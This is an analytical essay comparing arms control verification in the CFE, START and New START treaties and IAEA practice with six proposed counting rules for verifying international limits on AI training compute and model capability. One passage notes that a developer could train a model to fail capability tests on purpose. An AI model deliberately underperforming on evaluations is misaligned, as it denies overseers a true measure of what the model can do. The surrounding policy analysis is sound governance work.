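No dispute over the count ended any of the three treaties that took effect. The quarrel about naval tanks held up the CFE Treaty for months. It is the clearest case of a problem that better drafting could have prevented, since one sentence in the later settlement closed the gap. A rule that counted equipment from the day the talks opened would also have covered the weapons that the Soviet army sent east, although Moscow might then have refused to sign.

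Loss of inspection access did more damage. Attributed warhead numbers would have reduced the harm to New START by leaving each side with a rough figure, but they would not have restored inspectors' access to the silos.

Political withdrawal has ended more of these agreements than anything else, and counting rules have little effect on it. Germany and Japan abandoned the naval treaties after their governments changed. The United States never ratified SALT II and later left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* notes that "a technical problem once solved is never unsolved", while good relations can turn into confrontation almost overnight.

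Heavy inspection does not keep a treaty from expiring. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored verification in 31 arms control agreements, and the two highest-scoring treaties, START I and New START, have both expired, the latter without a successor. They scored 58.69 and 56.84 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the politics of the negotiations. They chose the weights behind the scores themselves, giving the most to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access. The scores measure the intensity of verification rather than the accuracy of a count.

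A counting rule that no longer matches the world can add to a state's reasons for leaving a treaty. The CFE Treaty set equal limits for two groups of states, and it kept those groups after the Warsaw Pact dissolved. The parties wrote a better rule in 1999, but a dispute over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova kept it from taking effect, so the old groups were still in the treaty when Russia suspended it in 2007.

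## Counting rules that could make AI limits measurable

An inspector in a data centre can count the chips but can't see what they are computing, much as a satellite could count missile silos but not the warheads inside them. Negotiators could adapt at least six counting rules to this problem. Two, attributed compute and the capability rule for model families, are new adaptations of the missile treaties. The other four take their main idea from published proposals, but their wording and arithmetic are new.

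### Attributed compute

*A covered cluster shall count as training one model at full speed, unless its owner shows otherwise.*

START I similarly counted an emptied silo as full. The nearest provision in a published draft AI agreement, by Scher and colleagues, is stricter because it would make owners switch chips off if inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing. Attribution would let the chips keep running but count the most computation they could have done.

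Take a site with 10,000 H100s, each capable of 989 trillion operations per second. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, its attributed compute is

10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the owner spent the whole period training one model at 40 percent utilisation, the true figure is 3.1 × 10^25, and the count of 7.7 × 10^25 is two and a half times that. The count would be the same if the site only answered users' questions, although the true figure would be zero. Inspectors need to know only the type and number of chips and the length of time, so they and the owner will arrive at the same total.

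The count overestimates the compute used as long as it assumes the fastest number format the chips support. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers at more than half the chips' top speed for that format would exceed a ceiling calculated for 16-bit numbers. The number attributed to a given cluster never changes, but developers learn to do more with the same compute, so the number becomes a less accurate guide to capability as quickly as any other compute threshold does.

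The operator of the inference site has good reason to object. Under the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, it would be in violation after 28 hours without having trained anything. To comply for 90 days, it would have to account for 98.7 percent of its chips' time. The rule also creates the incentive that Lowenthal saw in missile counting, because an owner whose cluster is counted as training either way has nothing to lose by using it for training.

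The words "unless its owner shows otherwise" would resolve both complaints if owners had a practical way to do so. Inspectors could re-run a random sample of the jobs in the owner's records on computers that both sides trust. If 300 randomly chosen chip-hours all match the record, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the recorded time is false. But Scher and Thiergart call such computers "a tall order".

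Inspectors also need an independent measure of how much work the chips did, in case the record leaves some of it out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from power use, network traffic and chip activity. The software is less accurate when developers spread training over several cloud providers. Power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on how much computation could be hidden, although re-running the declared work narrows the uncertainty. For now, few owners could justify a much lower number than the one attributed to them.

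### A discount for inference-only sites

*A site whose chips the parties have divided into groups, with only slow connections between the groups, shall count as its largest group.*

The precedent for this discount is the one for bombers. The physical arrangement, in groups of 128 chips, comes from Scher and Thiergart, and the counting rule is new. If the owner of the 10,000 H100s divided them into such groups, the compute attributed to the site over 90 days would fall from 7.7 × 10^25 to 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the proposed ceiling. Unlike New START's count of one warhead per bomber, the discounted figure has a physical basis, because it is the most compute that one group could perform by itself in that time.

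A rough calculation shows why slow connections are a good test. Suppose 128 H100s run a model with 400 billion parameters and write 50,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, sending the text takes 1.6 million bits per second. Training the same model across several groups of chips by the usual method would require each group to send the others its proposed adjustments to all 400 billion parameters after every step. At two bytes per parameter, that is 6.4 trillion bits, which would take 46 days over a connection just fast enough for the text. A connection a hundred times faster would still need about 11 hours per step, and training takes many thousands of steps.

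Inspectors would check the cables, seal the network equipment and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this requires only minor changes to existing technology. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, so inspectors would not have to attach devices to every chip.

The discount leads to an undercount if the groups find a way to work together. Researchers are developing training methods that exchange data much less often, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect these methods to make compute thresholds harder to maintain. Nobody can say how quickly they would make the discount inaccurate. A single discovery could make the permitted connection speed too high, so the parties would have to set it well below what the best known method needs. Even an isolated group can do substantial further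 training on an existing model. At full speed, 128 H100s pass the 10^23 FLOP limit on such training in nine days.

A more basic objection is that inference now adds capability. It can improve a reasoning model's answers, produce training data for a successor, or help with AI research. None of these uses requires fast connections between groups of chips. Scher and colleagues concede that checking whether anyone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing models were capable enough for this to matter much, but they expected monitoring to become harder as models improved. Inference also needs relatively few chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that checking what models are used for would give high confidence only if inspectors covered virtually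 all the relevant clusters.

START I's separate cap on missile warheads suggests a partial reply. An AI treaty could apply the discount only to its limit on training and separately cap the total processing speed of inference chips. That cap would limit how much the models could do without controlling what they do.

### Lists of chip types

*Every chip of a listed type shall count at its listed value, and any unlisted chip above an agreed speed shall count as the fastest type on the list until the parties add it.*

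The list of chips follows the CFE Treaty's lists of equipment, and Scher and Thiergart expect an AI treaty to include such a list. The default for unlisted chips and the listing of look-alikes at a value of zero are new.

An inspector would open a server, identify the chips and check their serial numbers. Scher and colleagues say that current AI chips are easy to tell from smartphone chips by their large amount of fast memory and their special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. They also warn that there is no sharp boundary between AI chips and other chips and that designs will change, so their draft does not rely on a list.

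Chips with disabled features would be the hardest to classify. Suppose a manufacturer sells a version of the H100 with a software lock that halves its speed. A thousand of these chips equal 500 H100-equivalents with the lock and 1,000 without it. The CFE Treaty's lists covered all versions of a vehicle, and the same approach would count the chips as 1,000 H100-equivalents. The parties could make an exception if the manufacturer had permanently destroyed half of the circuits, which a laboratory could confirm by testing a few samples. That exception would be stricter than the CFE Treaty's treatment of the MT-LB, whose alteration an army could probably have reversed.

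Lists undercount because they leave out look-alikes and slower chips. A chip's listed value does not change, since its top speed stays the same as it ages, but a list goes out of date whenever a new chip appears. Under the default, an unlisted chip uses up more of its owner's allowance than it should, which gives manufacturers a reason to report new chips promptly.

Critics can fairly say that this rule counts the wrong thing, since a list cannot correct for better training methods. If training became efficient enough for home computers, the parties would have to either exempt those computers or inspect private houses. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. A chip limit would therefore be useful only while dangerous training requires unusual hardware.

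### A capability rule for model families

*Every model in a family shall count at the best result that any version of the family has achieved in the agreed tests.*

In the missile treaties, one flight test could decide how a whole type of missile counted. Under a similar rule for AI, one model's test result could decide how its whole family counted. This would address governments' concerns more directly than any compute limit. The treaty would have to define a family by descent. A model would belong to a family if its developer started from another member's weights or trained it largely on another member's output. That would include distilled models, for which the EU's compute count leaves out the compute used to train the parent model.

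The result would be too high for the weaker members. A small distilled model, for example, would count the same as its large parent.

The result would be too low if the tests didn't bring out everything a model can do. Scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and number of attempts. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 30 percent of its attempts. If the harness allows ten independent attempts and the user can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97 percent. Under a treaty limit of 50 percent, the model would comply if the harness allowed one attempt but not if it allowed ten.

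Counting a model's best result under any harness that either side has run would settle which score applies. It would also address a version of Carter's worry about SALT II, since a developer could otherwise test a model without tools and add them after approval. But the count could rise long after the model's release, suddenly making it illegal although nobody had changed it. Scher and colleagues note that someone might discover a new way of prompting an old model that greatly improves its performance.

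Tests also become less useful for comparing the leading models as those models improve. A *benchmark*, or standard set of test tasks, is *saturated* when the leading models complete nearly all of it. Two models that score 98 and 99 percent may perform very differently on harder tasks. Saturation is a serious problem for a rule that compares models with the current best, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities does. It matters little for a fixed limit in the middle of the scale, since a limit of 50 percent means the same thing however many models score 100.

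Tasks can also leak into training data, so a model may score well because it was trained on the answers. The parties would need to keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly. They could check whether a new set was as hard as the old one by running both on the same older models and comparing the scores. With good replacements this rule would drift more slowly than the other five, but the parties could disagree over each replacement.

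Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one the owner uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the model from the inspectors and the tests from the owner. The same hardware could check that the weights under test match those in use. They caution that existing chips may not withstand attack by a determined government and that the science of testing is at an early stage. A developer could also train its model to fail the tests on purpose.

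The most serious objection is that software is not a physical item that inspectors can count. Inspectors could watch a crew demolish a silo, but an owner can copy a model to another drive, and no inspection can prove that the last copy is gone. Counting families of models rather than individual copies partly avoids this problem, because inspectors need to test a model only once, however many copies exist. Running many copies of a large model also takes chips, which inspectors can count. Neither method helps with a model small enough to run on an office computer.

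A model can be tested only once it exists, so a capability rule can restrict its use but cannot prevent its creation. Baker and colleagues observe that proving a model scores below a given level on a test does not prove that the test covers the danger.

### A significant quantity of compute

*Inspectors shall visit each site at least twice in the time that its chips would need to perform 10^24 FLOP.*

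The IAEA's significant quantity and timeliness goals are the model. If inspectors visit twice in that time at even intervals, they arrive before anyone can be more than half finished with a prohibited run. With H100s at 40 percent utilisation, the schedule would be:

| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Longest interval between visits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 293 days | 146 days |
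| 1,000 | 29 days | 15 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 1.5 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3.5 hours |

The calculation should use pessimistic assumptions, as the IAEA does for its conversion times. Assuming 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation would shorten all these times by 60 percent.

Visits would be practical for sites with up to about 1,000 chips, and larger sites would need inspectors or sensors there all the time. But a country with 100 sites of 1,000 chips each would receive about 2,500 visits a year, whereas New START allowed 18. Inspectors would also need records of what the chips had done since the last visit, because inspecting the machines would show only what was running that day.

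*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) uses the IAEA's experience to estimate how many chips inspectors would have to examine. It assumes that a serious violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year and that the world has 2.5 billion chips, a figure chosen to be far above the real number. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation. The paper estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its inventories and checks another 25,000 seals.

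The calculation behind those figures is roughly

chips to examine ≈ 2.3 × all chips ÷ chips used in the violation.

Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced chips. Inspectors would need to examine about 46,500 of them to catch a violation that uses 1,000 chips, and 2.9 million to catch one that uses 16. If the chips kept no records, inspectors would have to draw a new sample every 29 days, because a violation with 1,000 chips could be over in that time. They would then examine more than half a million chips a year.

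Sampling works only for chips that someone has declared. For suspected secret sites, Scher and colleagues propose *challenge inspections*, in which a country has to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In that time, 10,000 H100s could complete a third of a prohibited run, and 100,000 could complete three. The United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so on a plain reading of the draft, either could block an inspection on its own territory.

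The schedule makes inspectors less likely to notice smaller runs, which is a mistake if a dangerous model needs less than 10^24 FLOP. The IAEA's number refers to the amount of plutonium in a bomb, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. A number used only to plan visits can be wrong without putting anyone in violation, and the IAEA has worked with a disputed figure for decades. However, the plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall by two-thirds a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls that fast, after two years 1,000 H100s could do in about three days what used to take them 29 days.

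### Thresholds that fall on a schedule

*Every FLOP threshold shall fall to a third of its value each year, unless the standing body unanimously adopts a different figure.*

START I lowered its warhead ceiling in stages on dates fixed in advance. For AI, Scher and colleagues propose a technical body that would test models trained within the limits and use the results to revise the thresholds. Their draft also provides for a review conference every three years, by which time a threefold yearly drift would have compounded to a factor of 27. The automatic schedule is new, and is meant to change what happens when the parties disagree, since a threshold that can change only by decision tends to stay where it is, as the EU's has.

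To check the rate, the standing body would need a series of models with known training compute and test scores comparable from year to year. The check would therefore depend on both compute estimates and capability tests, and would have the weaknesses of each.

An error in the assumed rate also compounds. If the compute needed for a given capability actually falls sixfold a year, the threshold will be eight times too high after three years. If it falls 1.8-fold a year, the low end of Ho and colleagues' interval, the threshold will be nearly five times too low. Because the error can go either way, governments could not correct for it as they could with bombers. Regular measurement would keep the error smaller than it would be under a fixed threshold, if the members could agree on the results.

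A falling threshold would eventually drop below what inspectors can detect. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years, and a single H100 at 40 percent utilisation could exceed that in four months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as thresholds come down. Even now, they cannot rule out well-concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

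The parties could stop the schedule at the smallest training run that inspectors had a reasonable chance of finding, and agree in advance to negotiate a different kind of limit when they reached it. The treaty would then give the parties a limited but fairly predictable amount of time. Companies would also know years ahead which training runs would become illegal, which is easier to plan for than an emergency decision.

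### What inspectors could check today

The ranking starts with the rule that needs the least new technology:

| Rank | Rule | What inspectors could check now | What is missing | Limit it would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists of chip types | Type and number of chips at declared sites | A way to find undeclared chips | On chips |
| 2 | Attributed compute | The maximum compute of a declared cluster | Reliable proof that the owner trained less or not at all | On runs |
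| 3 | Inference discount | Cables, seals and network equipment | Assurance that slow connections still prevent training | On runs, and on chips if inference has its own cap |
| 4 | Significant quantity | Declared sites with up to about 1,000 chips, by regular visits | Trusted records of use, and continuous monitoring of larger sites | On runs |
| 5 | Scheduled thresholds | Whether the threshold has changed on time | A dependable measure of drift | On runs, adjusted to follow capability |
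| 6 | Capability rule | Scores of models that owners submit | Proof that the tests are adequate and that owners use the same models | On capability |

The order of the middle ranks is debatable. The inference discount comes third because it relies on equipment that inspectors can see, but one advance in training methods could lower its rank. The significant quantity would rank higher if chips kept records that their owners could not falsify. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand a government trying to cheat in secret.

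The first three rules work well together. The list gives each chip a value, attribution turns the chips into a maximum amount of training, and the discount lets most inference continue. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP per site every 90 days, the owner of the 10,000 H100s could keep no more than 1,300 of them in one fast network, but could divide the rest into small groups for inference. Inspectors could check this by counting chips and tracing cables, without seeing any code.

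A developer might still save an unfinished model and continue training it in the next 90-day period. To prevent that, the treaty would have to add the periods together unless the owner could show that it had started a new model. Inspectors could not verify such a claim by counting chips, so the count would usually be too high for honest developers.

None of the six rules covers chips that inspectors do not know about. Baker and colleagues think the methods closest to ready for finding such chips are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and staff interviews. They expect that owners can get around devices in or attached to the chips until researchers have made substantial progress. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, so it is least likely to expose the small sites that satellites also miss.
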